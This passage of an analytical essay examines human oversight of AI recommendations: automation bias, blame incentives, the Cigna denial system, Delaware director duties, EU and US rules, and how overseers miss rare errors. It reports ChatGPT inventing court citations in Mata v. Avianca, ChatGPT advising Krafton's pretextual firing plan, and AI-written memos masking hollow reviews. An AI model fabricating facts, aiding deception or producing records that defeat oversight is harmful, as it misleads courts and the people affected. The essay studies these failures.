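Her explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame. In her model, a judge weighs the expected harm of detaining someone against the expected blame if a released defendant causes trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge rates detention as a harm of 3 and blame as a harm of 10. If money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping a man in jail, its expected harm is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If he has a 20 percent chance of offending or missing court when money is not required, the expected harm of leniency is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the judge requires money. If a recommendation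 to be lenient reduces the blame from 10 to 7, the expected harm of leniency falls to 1.4, and the judge lets him go.

The man is equally dangerous in both cases, and the judge has the same information about him. The only difference in the second case is that she can tell critics she followed the state's advice. Albright mentions similar evidence from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for the whole fall.

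A recommendation can therefore work as an informal safe harbor, even if no law protects those who follow it. It protects overseers who agree with it whether or not they have checked anything, which is worse for scrutiny than a safe harbor that at least requires a review.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation. Many workplaces have similar rules, because departures are rarer and managers want to understand them. Such a rule makes agreeing with a recommendation less work than departing from it.

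The model can show how much this matters. Suppose the benefits officer has read a file and thinks that the recommendation is wrong with probability w. If she approves it and it is wrong, she expects to lose A. If she rejects it and it was right, she expects to lose D. Writing the reasons for a rejection costs her k. Approval then has an expected cost of wA, while rejection costs (1 − w)D + k. She rejects only if:

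w > (D + k) / (A + D)

Suppose a wrong approval (A) and a wrong rejection (D) each cost the reviewer an expected $100, given that most errors are never discovered. If she can reject without writing reasons, she rejects whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If a rejection requires written reasons that take $30 worth of effort, she has to be more than 65 percent sure the recommendation is wrong. If agreeing with the AI also protects her, so that a wrong approval costs her only $40, she has to be about 93 percent sure. If a wrong approval costs her $30 or less, she never rejects, even when she is certain the recommendation is wrong.

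This also weakens her reason to read the file. Reading is useful to her only if it might change what she does, and an officer who needs to be 93 percent sure will rarely find enough evidence in a bank statement. Every rejection would still come with careful reasons, so a reviewer who read only those reasons would conclude that officers were thinking hard.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, considering only the effect of blame. In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe and a risky action. If she takes the risk against the algorithm's advice and it goes badly, she suffers an extra loss. The prospect of this loss makes her follow the advice more than she should, given what she knows. They suggest making recommendations less cautious and withholding advice when the algorithm is least certain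 which decision is right.

Albright gives examples of this extra loss. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant given low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match the risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it would be to let a patient go after an algorithm rated the patient high risk.

None of this evidence directly tests a rule that requires written reasons only for disagreement. Kentucky's comes closest, but it can't isolate the rule's effect because the state introduced the recommendations and the requirement to give a reason at the same time. The requirement also took little effort to meet, since a couple of words such as "flight risk" would do. Judges still overruled most recommendations, which suggests that when the effort of giving a reason (k) is small, it does not matter much to someone who strongly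 fears the consequences of agreeing.

An agency could test explanation rules directly by randomly assigning officers to explain only rejections, only approvals, both or neither. It would need to know which recommendations were wrong to tell whether a rule improved officers' judgment or only changed the number of approvals. Requiring reasons for every decision removes the bias toward agreement, since officers then have to explain either choice. But most recommendations are correct, and an officer who has to explain 95 routine approvals will soon start reusing a standard paragraph.

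### Denials in 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna is a well-known example of how little effort people can put into agreeing with a system's recommendation. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported on a system called PxDx, which compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna considered acceptable for it. When they did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or roughly 100 hours of work in total.

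An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is too short for a doctor to open a patient's file. According to ProPublica, doctors signed the denials in batches. They may have examined a few claims properly, but then the rest received even less time than the average. A record that a doctor denied a claim would therefore not show that the doctor had reviewed it.

Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology for common, low-cost procedures and did not use AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for oversight, because a person formally made a decision that a machine had prepared. The timing does affect how serious the harm was, although a patient who has already had the test may still get the bill.

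Patients filed a class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others go ahead. The patients relied partly on the wording of their insurance plans, which required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge ruled on whether they had described a valid claim, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

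The Cigna case differs from the experiments because the doctors' employer designed the process and saved money whenever the doctors agreed with the system. Accountability to an employer makes people scrutinize advice only if the employer wants them to. If Cigna had judged its doctors by the number of claims they closed, a doctor who read the files would have looked like a poor performer.

### Does a duty to oversee make things worse?

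Ben Green thinks cases like this reveal a problem with oversight duties themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues quote his complaint that the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

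He also argues that the duty does harm. An agency that puts a person in the process can adopt a flawed algorithm, say that an official makes the final decision, and blame the official when something goes wrong. Without that person, it would have to show that the algorithm was good enough to decide people's benefits or freedom. In Green's view, oversight policies help to "legitimize" algorithms that an agency should not be using. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public approves the algorithm.

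Wilson and colleagues apply the argument to AI in general. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims of polluting companies, because it reassures people without saying what the human does. They also cite a survey of over a hundred studies, which found that, on average, combinations of people and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while combinations did better in creative work.

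Green's claim about ability is too broad if it means that people can never oversee a machine. Students in the simulator caught more errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy, and people in Buçinca's experiment relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first. But both groups had a task in which checking could reveal the answer, and most policies do not require anyone to establish whether the overseer has such a task. An official may also be useful in other ways, such as explaining a decision to the person it affects or correcting an error once someone has pointed it out.

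His claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it concerns agencies' incentives. Measuring the effect would require comparing agencies that must provide human oversight with similar ones that need not. The judges in Albright's study give the claim some support. They used the state's recommendation as cover for their decisions, and an agency can similarly use an official's signature as cover for its algorithm. When both happen, the officer can blame the system and the agency can blame the officer, so neither takes responsibility for the mistake to the man who lost his disability payments.

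## What must people who act on AI recommendations be able to show today?

If the man who lost his disability payments challenges the decision, the agency may have to prove something about how its officer made it. The applicable law determines what the agency must prove and how much a well-kept file helps. Company directors have one of the most generous rules, and lawyers still disagree about how it applies to AI.

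### Can directors rely on an AI system as they rely on an expert?

Directors cannot check everything they hear, so Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* fully protects those who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on "any other person" if the directors reasonably believe that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the person was chosen with reasonable care by the company or on its behalf. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) gives typical examples, such as accountants who review financial statements and consultants who assess bonuses.

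The protection has limits. Trans Union's directors argued in *Van Gorkom* that they had relied on a 20-minute talk by Van Gorkom, their chief executive. The majority replied that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance", and Van Gorkom had not read the agreement he was describing. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an earlier appeal in the Disney litigation, the Delaware Supreme Court listed several ways for a shareholder to defeat the defense. She can show, for example, that the directors did not rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. So in theory a board that files an expert's report unread has no protection, but the shareholder has to find out that nobody read it.

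An AI system probably cannot be "any other person" under section 141(e). Section 141(b) requires every director to be a "natural person", while section 141(e) uses only "person", which lawyers usually take to include firms such as investment banks, but an AI system is neither a human being nor a firm. The law firm OGC, writing on Mondaq, concludes that an AI system does not qualify and that directors must instead rely on the people who use the system and validate its output.

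These conditions leave a large gap. Suppose a chief financial officer asks an AI system to forecast another company's earnings and puts the forecast in her report to the board. The directors are relying on an officer, and the conditions about expert competence and careful selection apply only to outsiders. They therefore face fewer conditions when the AI's work arrives under an officer's name than when a bank presents its own analysis. They still need good faith, which a director might lack if he knew that the officer had checked nothing, but a director who never asked wouldn't know that.

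### When does a board still make its own decision?

Legal scholars have mostly asked the broader question of whether courts should defer at all to a board that follows an AI system. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, argues that such a system resembles neither a tool nor an expert. She imagines a board considering listing its company on the stock market. The board could use a simple regression to predict how highly investors will value the company from the profitability of similar listed companies, and everyone could see what went into the estimate. A machine-learning system might predict better by finding patterns in far more data. But it might draw on the chief executive's looks or the number of coffee shops around the stock exchange, and the board might never learn which variables mattered.

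If a banker had made the forecast, a director could ask why looks should matter and whether a recent change in the market would alter the result. Langenbucher thinks a director can't have a real equivalent of this dialogue with an AI system, because the system finds correlations and usually can't offer a causal explanation. A list of the variables the system used helps little if those variables look convincing and the mistake is somewhere else, such as in the training data.

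German courts already require directors to question experts. In a leading case that Langenbucher describes, an executive board raised capital in a way courts later declared illegal. The board had relied on advice from a law firm, one of whose partners sat on the company's supervisory board. The court held that the directors should have checked for themselves whether the advice was plausible, even though they weren't lawyers. Directors would struggle to apply this check to a forecast that nobody can explain.

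Langenbucher's point about dialogue is partly out of date. A director can now ask an AI advisor to rerun a forecast without a suspicious variable and get an answer within minutes. But the accompanying explanation may not describe what produced the forecast, so she could have a long, fluent conversation and learn very little.

Langenbucher suggests, without proposing a rule, that courts' scrutiny should depend on how far the decision is a business judgment and how much of it the board hands over to the AI system. A board that pursues a system's idea for a new antibiotic is clearly making its own decision, because it can weigh the chance that the idea is wrong like any other business risk. She leaves open whether the same is true of directors who appoint a new board member on the system's recommendation, despite their own misgivings.

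Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, worry more about directors who don't use AI. They predict that courts will stop treating such directors as properly informed once the technology is accurate, affordable and common in business. They call this future duty the "AI judgment rule". They accept that the duty has limits, because AI offers little where there is no relevant data, as with unprecedented geopolitical events. They report that even in hiring executives, 70 percent of the variation in performance remains unexplained.

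Delaware courts don't have to accept this prediction, and current law weighs against it. A board that ignored AI would breach its duty of care only if it was grossly negligent, and Laster's opinion on Market Basket treated the decision about how much information to gather as a business judgment. But if Helleringer and Möslein are right, directors who never consult an AI system will look uninformed, and those who overrule one and turn out to be wrong will have to explain why they thought they knew better. Directors would then be safest agreeing with the system, just as Kentucky's judges were safest following the state's recommendation.

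Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that courts should defer to directors only where AI tools "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment". Directors who merely agree with an AI recommendation would not receive deference. The business judgment rule rests on the idea that directors, however fallible, made the decision themselves. If an AI system effectively made it, the rule protects directors who handed over that responsibility. Montagnani and Passador compare these directors to those in *Del Monte* (2011), whom a Delaware judge criticized for relying on bankers with a conflict of interest without properly questioning them. Companies that sell AI systems may likewise have commercial interests that differ from their customers'.

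The principle is sound but hard to apply, because a board that used AI to support its judgment and a board that let AI replace it can have identical minutes. Montagnani and Passador warn that oversight could become a performance in which documents replace judgment. Yet they suggest boards could offer evidence such as traceable records of deliberation, procedures for escalating odd results and structured reviews of AI governance, all of which a company can produce without any director changing her mind. They also want directors to document their disagreements with the system. This is more promising, because a board that has rejected some of its AI advisor's recommendations, for reasons that fit the facts, has at least shown that it can reject them.

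### No Delaware ruling on the oversight of AI

Directors' duty of oversight also covers the AI that the rest of the company uses. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that, as of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed in this duty by neglecting the risks of AI. In Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, lawyers at the firm Akerman also report no final decision.

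The nearest cases concern how companies promote and train AI, not how people act on its recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a ruling by Chancellor McCormick that a company can be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports on a California lawsuit in which shareholders allege that Google trained its models unlawfully on other people's work and that its parent company's board ignored warnings.

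Pierluigi Matera expects courts to keep the existing test, which requires bad faith. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that AI changes how directors prove good faith but not what the law requires of them. Directors would have to show that they understood a model's role in monitoring risks, that someone validated the model and reviewed it periodically, and that its warnings had a way to reach the board. They would not need to understand how the model works.

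His argument also exposes a weakness in the duty. Companies increasingly use AI to decide which compliance problems and internal complaints deserve attention. Directors can't consciously ignore a warning they never received, so a system that filters out too many warnings makes the company less safe and its directors harder to sue. Zurn's 2026 ruling on Boeing followed similar reasoning.

To deal with this, Matera would treat signs that the monitoring system itself is failing as red flags. These could include a sudden drop in alerts or a whistleblower's complaint about something the system should have caught. This would help only if such signs reach the board from outside the system. Directors who get all their information from one AI-filtered report may see falling alerts and conclude that things are going well.

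### *Krafton*: a chief executive's conversations with ChatGPT

The best-known Delaware ruling on a business leader who took advice from AI is about a contract, not directors' duties. In 2021, the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million and promised an earnout, a further payment of $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's later revenue above $69.8 million, up to a maximum of $250 million. The contract let the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, keep control of operations, and Krafton could fire them only for causes such as fraud or gross misconduct.

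According to *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), the Court of Chancery's opinion after a three-day trial, a sequel was nearly ready when Krafton's finance team projected in spring 2025 that releasing it in August would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, thought the contract was a bad deal and feared looking like a "pushover". On June 2, a colleague warned him that firing the three leaders would probably not cancel the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit.

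Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He persisted and, at the chatbot's suggestion, set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. In case the negotiations failed, ChatGPT recommended that Krafton tell the public it was protecting quality and fans' trust, secure the right to publish the game, and prepare materials for its legal defense.

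Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month. It blocked the studio from releasing the game on the online store Steam and posted a message to fans that falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to return to the project. On July 1, it fired all three leaders, and the only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. By the trial it had replaced this reason with others, which Will found were pretexts. In March 2026, she put Gill back in charge and extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of his absence. She left any damages for a second phase of the case.

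*Krafton* is a contract case, not a business judgment case. The studio's former owners sued Krafton for breaking its promises to them. Will therefore did not have to decide whether Kim had informed himself properly or served Krafton's shareholders in good faith, though Kim had told a colleague that being a pushover would breach a director's duty. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger note in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the opinion sets no new legal standard for using AI. Citing it as a ruling on how directors may use a chatbot would read too much into it.

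The case is relevant here because Krafton gave a respectable reason for the firings in its official documents, while Kim's exchanges with ChatGPT and his messages to colleagues showed what he had been trying to achieve. Kim admitted deleting some of the ChatGPT logs, including the conversation in which he learned that the earnout would be hard to cancel. That answer is known because he had complained about it to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The plan also included preparing a written defense, so the logs recorded both what Krafton wanted to do and how it meant to justify it afterward.

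AI logs could reveal just as much about a board. Minutes may truthfully state that the directors discussed an acquisition and considered the risks. The log might show that a director asked the AI advisor what would happen if sales fell by a fifth and then for the source of a figure, or that she instead asked for a three-sentence summary. Because people often write to a chatbot before they settle on a position, the log can include deliberation that the minutes leave out, or show that there was none. In the model, this raises t, the chance that a court recognizes a hollow record.

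Several things limit the gain. The logs in *Krafton* came out in a contract dispute, where the two sides exchanged documents and questioned witnesses before trial. Shareholders who suspect their own board of carelessness rarely reach that stage, and Delaware's 2025 limits on inspecting company records would usually prevent them from seeing a director's chats with an AI system. Dhanawade and colleagues also tell companies that such chats may not be confidential as a conversation with a lawyer is, and advise them to adopt a suitable policy on how long to keep them. Some companies will respond by keeping fewer records. At others, directors may learn to type a few searching questions just to have them in the log, which is easy to do.

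### Hiring, credit, benefits and medical care

People who use AI to make decisions about others face stricter rules than directors do. These rules mostly apply to the organization rather than the individual overseer, and they treat paperwork differently.

| Rule | Who must show what | What good paperwork is worth |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's developer: that people can effectively oversee it | A presumption, if the developer followed official EU standards |
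| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organization using it: that it assigned capable people with authority | Evidence |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organization: that a person had a real influence on the decision | Evidence |
| Colorado's revised law | The company: that it gave the required notices and offered human review | Evidence |
| Texas's AI law | The company: that it found the violation itself while following a recognized framework | A defense |
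| California's rule for health insurers | The insurer: that a qualified professional considered the patient's own records | Evidence |

The main oversight rules in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits and many that companies use in hiring and lending. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organization must also keep the system's logs for at least six months,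 which could preserve some of the evidence that Kim deleted.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias arises where people use the system and depends partly on their working conditions, but the duty to make overseers aware of it falls on a developer who may never see their workplace. A developer might try to meet this duty with an on-screen warning, but such a reminder did little to reduce the bias in Skitka's students. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities can easily enforce the duty, because showing that bias distorted a decision often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

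Nobody has to meet these requirements yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A benefits agency therefore has until December 2027 to decide what it would show an inspector. It could easily show training certificates and a chart of who oversees what, but it would find it harder to prove that its officers have the time and authority to reject a recommendation.

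The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with serious effects if an organization makes it solely by automated means. Exceptions include explicit consent, but the person can then usually demand that a human step in. An organization can avoid the article by involving a human from the start, which gives it an obvious reason to add token human approval. European regulators anticipated this. Under guidelines they adopted in 2018, the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's output without really influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

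The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA wouldn't say how it weighted her data, arguing that it only produced scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the decision, since the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

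After *SCHUFA*, an agency needs evidence that its officers sometimes reach a different result from the one the AI recommends; a signature alone is not enough. The rate of disagreement proves little by itself, because officers who approve 99 percent of recommendations may be careless, or the recommendations may be excellent. The agency would have better evidence if it could identify the files where an officer disagreed and say what she found in them.

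American states have experimented with more generous treatment. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. A company that ran a risk-management program, assessed its systems' effects and gave the required notices would have been presumed to have taken such care, though the state's attorney general could have tried to rebut the presumption. Lawmakers postponed the act and then replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. The revised law, which applies from January 1, 2027, drops both the duty of care and the presumption. Instead, it requires companies to tell people when they are using such a system, explain decisions that go against them, and give them a chance to correct their data and ask for human review.

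The change moves human review from the start of the process to the end. An officer who reviews every recommendation will find few errors, but a person who requests a review has usually noticed something wrong and can point to it. The man with the insurance payout would have known at once that it wasn't a wage. But people who don't understand the decision, or are too ill or busy to respond, get no review.

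Texas's law, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a safe harbor. Among other things, it forbids companies to build or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Requiring the company to find the violation is sensible, because a company that follows a framework only on paper is unlikely to find anything. But the defense depends on how a company manages its systems and doesn't specify how carefully an individual officer must read a file.

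Rules for health insurers are more specific about individual decisions. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional, not an AI system, to make any denial based on medical necessity. That person must first consider the patient's medical history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

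Rules like these specify what the doctor has to look at, which makes a false record easier to expose than a general statement that a review took place. A signature that took 1.2 seconds would be evidence against the insurer, since nobody can consider a medical history in that time. An insurer could still comply with a superficial review, for instance by giving doctors two minutes and a summary written by the same system that recommended the denial.

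### Rules that look at results

Under American employment law, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disadvantages one group even if nobody meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court established this in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and aptitude tests for jobs that didn't need them. If an AI system recommends interviews for 60 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women, and applicants prove this gap, the employer has to show that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. A recruiter's careful review of each recommendation does not help the employer unless it closed the gap.

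This rule covers errors that cannot be found by reviewing a single file. A recruiter may find a plausible reason to reject one woman's application, and the pattern appears only when someone counts the rejections. Langenbucher asks whether a board could claim that it did not discriminate because it had outsourced the decision to an AI system. Under a rule based on effects, it could not. Governments disagree about whether to have such a rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority, although applicants can still sue. Under the Texas law, a difference in results is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate.

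The EU's new product liability directive applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable, however careful it was, if a defect in its product causes injury, damage to property or loss of personal data. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

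Records matter here mostly because withholding them puts a party at a disadvantage. The directive holds the product's maker responsible, not the doctor or officer who followed the product's advice, so it gives the maker a reason to improve the product but gives the doctor or officer no reason to check the advice. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the man who fell behind on his rent couldn't use it.

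Lawyers who file invented citations have faced some of the clearest consequences of trusting AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One had done the research, and the other had signed the brief without reading the cases. The two stood by the citations for weeks after the airline's lawyers could not find the cases. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

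More prominent lawyers have since made similar mistakes. Richards, Layton & Finger, a leading Delaware firm, apologized to the Court of Chancery for a filing that contained AI-generated errors and asked it not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not working and removed three lawyers from a case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, over invented citations. One was a supervising partner who had not checked them. The judge did not punish their firm because it had warned its lawyers about AI and responded quickly.

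Rule 11 of the federal courts' procedural rules is formally a process standard, because it treats a lawyer's signature as a promise that she has made a reasonable inquiry. In practice, a fake citation is enough to show that she hasn't, because anyone can look up a case in a minute and will nearly always notice if it doesn't exist. If lawyers who check catch 99 percent of invented citations, a lawyer who doesn't check is 100 times as likely to file one. A judge who first thought that one lawyer in five doesn't check should be about 96 percent sure, after seeing a fake case, that this lawyer didn't. By the same reasoning, the benefits officer's reviewer became only 56 percent sure, up from 20, because even careful officers miss some errors.

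Invented citations are also more likely to be discovered than other mistakes, because they appear in a public document and the opposing lawyer is paid to look for them, while no one has that job for the benefits officer's file.

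## What happens to each standard when the AI knows more than its overseer?

A lawyer can expose an invented citation in a minute because she knows where to look and what she should find there. An overseer whose AI advisor knows more than she does often can't tell where to check its advice or what she should find. The advisor makes fewer mistakes, so she rarely finds one when she looks, and the remaining ones are harder for her to recognize. The advisor can also write the documents that a court would use to judge the overseer.

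### People miss rare errors even when they look

In the earlier model, the advisor's error rate (p) had no effect on the share of errors the overseer caught (q). In practice, people miss a larger share of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Training does not prevent this. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on dividing cases between people and algorithms, cites a 2013 study in which Wolfe and colleagues found the same weakness in newly trained airport screeners.

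An agency could respond by having several people review each recommendation. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested this approach with people who label data for AI systems, and combining their judgments usually reduced the share of targets they missed. But in one study, where targets made up 10 percent of cases, individuals missed more than half of the targets and groups missed even more. Majority voting increases misses when each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than catch it. If three reviewers each independently miss 60 percent of an advisor's errors, their majority vote will miss about 65 percent. Letting any one reviewer block an approval would cut that to 22 percent, but each reviewer's false alarms would also block correct recommendations.

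People may stay alert only briefly after a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised AI agents on multi-step tasks, and some of the work contained defects that produced no error message. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are tiny, so the pattern is only suggestive. Participants often felt highly confident after missing a defect, and feedback on the previous round did not make them more cautious.

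If q falls along with p, an outcome standard weakens faster than in the model. Suppose the advisor's error rate, p, falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the officer's detection rate, q, falls from 40 percent to 20 percent because she so rarely finds anything. With a $10,000 sanction, reading a file is then worth $10 to her instead of $200. Random audits of how officers review can still make her read the files, but they can't easily make her expect to find an error.

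### Some errors are beyond the overseer

Careful reading helps only if the overseer can recognize a mistake when she sees it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews over a hundred experiments. When people were better than the AI, teams outperformed people working alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, teams did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

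The table shows accuracy in two of those experiments and success rates from a later study of rare diseases. The two experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Handling rare-disease cases from start to finish | 0.8% | 21.3% | 10.0% |

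Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and today's models are far stronger. The last row comes from *RareLens* (2026), in which physicians using an AI system did much better than physicians without it, but less than half as well as the system alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials with less dramatic results. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors using it had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

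Many other studies report that AI helps doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with a language model's help, and changes for the better outnumbered those for the worse by almost five to one. But a doctor can become more accurate just by copying the model's good answers, which isn't oversight, because an overseer is supposed to improve on the advisor.

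Physicians seem to defer to AI more in cases outside their expertise. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote treatment plans and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1 percent of familiar cases but only 7.5 percent of specialist ones. This was mostly sensible, since their adherence to guidelines in the specialist cases doubled, from 30.2 to 60.4 percent. One physician also rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirming test. Deference is harmful when the advice is bad. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gave clinicians advice from an inaccurate AI, and the share of their treatment decisions that were correct fell from 62 to 50 percent. Withholding the AI's least certain predictions raised that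 share to 55 percent, but clinicians still left patients who needed treatment untreated more often than they had without AI.

### How little meddling it takes to do harm

The earlier model also assumed that the officer never rejects a correct recommendation. Suppose instead that she overturns a share u of them. Her review improves accuracy only if she fixes more mistakes than she introduces:

pq > (1 − p)u

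If the advisor is wrong 5 percent of the time and the overseer catches 40 percent of its errors, she can overturn about one in 48 correct recommendations before she introduces more errors than she fixes. If the advisor is wrong 0.5 percent of the time, the limit falls to about one in 500. If she also catches only 10 percent of the remaining errors, it falls to about one in 2,000, and hardly anyone reads bank statements that reliably.

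An outcome standard then punishes officers almost at random. With a detection rate of 10 percent, careful officers miss 90 of every 100 errors and careless ones miss all 100. A wrong approval should therefore raise a reviewer's estimate of the chance that an officer is careless only from 20 to 22 percent, not to 56 percent as in the earlier example. A process standard is fairer to officers, but the agency pays $50 for a reading that prevents an average of $5 of harm.

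People may not agree on what counts as an error. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians rated the same patient records, and their agreement on whether there had been a mistake scored 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An appeal can settle whether a payout was a wage, but for many medical decisions, an outcome standard would depend on which expert the court believed.

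The evidence is more favorable to people when they judge independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, this beat the usual approach of showing people the AI's advice. It also beat advice with explanations, except where people's accuracy was no better than chance. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar result from over 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that mixed people and AI systems beat groups of only people or only AI systems because the two make different mistakes. So a person who knows less than the AI can still contribute, but mostly by forming her own opinion, and the usual approval step asks her to react to the AI's instead.

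### The AI can write the record too

Writing a convincing memo about a file used to take work, especially for someone who hadn't read the file, so a process standard gave officers some reason to read it even when courts rarely recognized a hollow record. Suppose that a good memo costs the officer $10 of effort if she has read the file and $40 if she has to invent it. With the model's original numbers, reading the file and writing the memo cost her $60, while faking the memo costs $65, including $25 in expected sanctions, so she reads. If an AI system writes either memo for free, reading costs $50 and faking costs $25, so she stops reading. If the AI's memos are also so good that courts recognize 1 percent of hollow records instead of 5 percent, faking costs her only $5.

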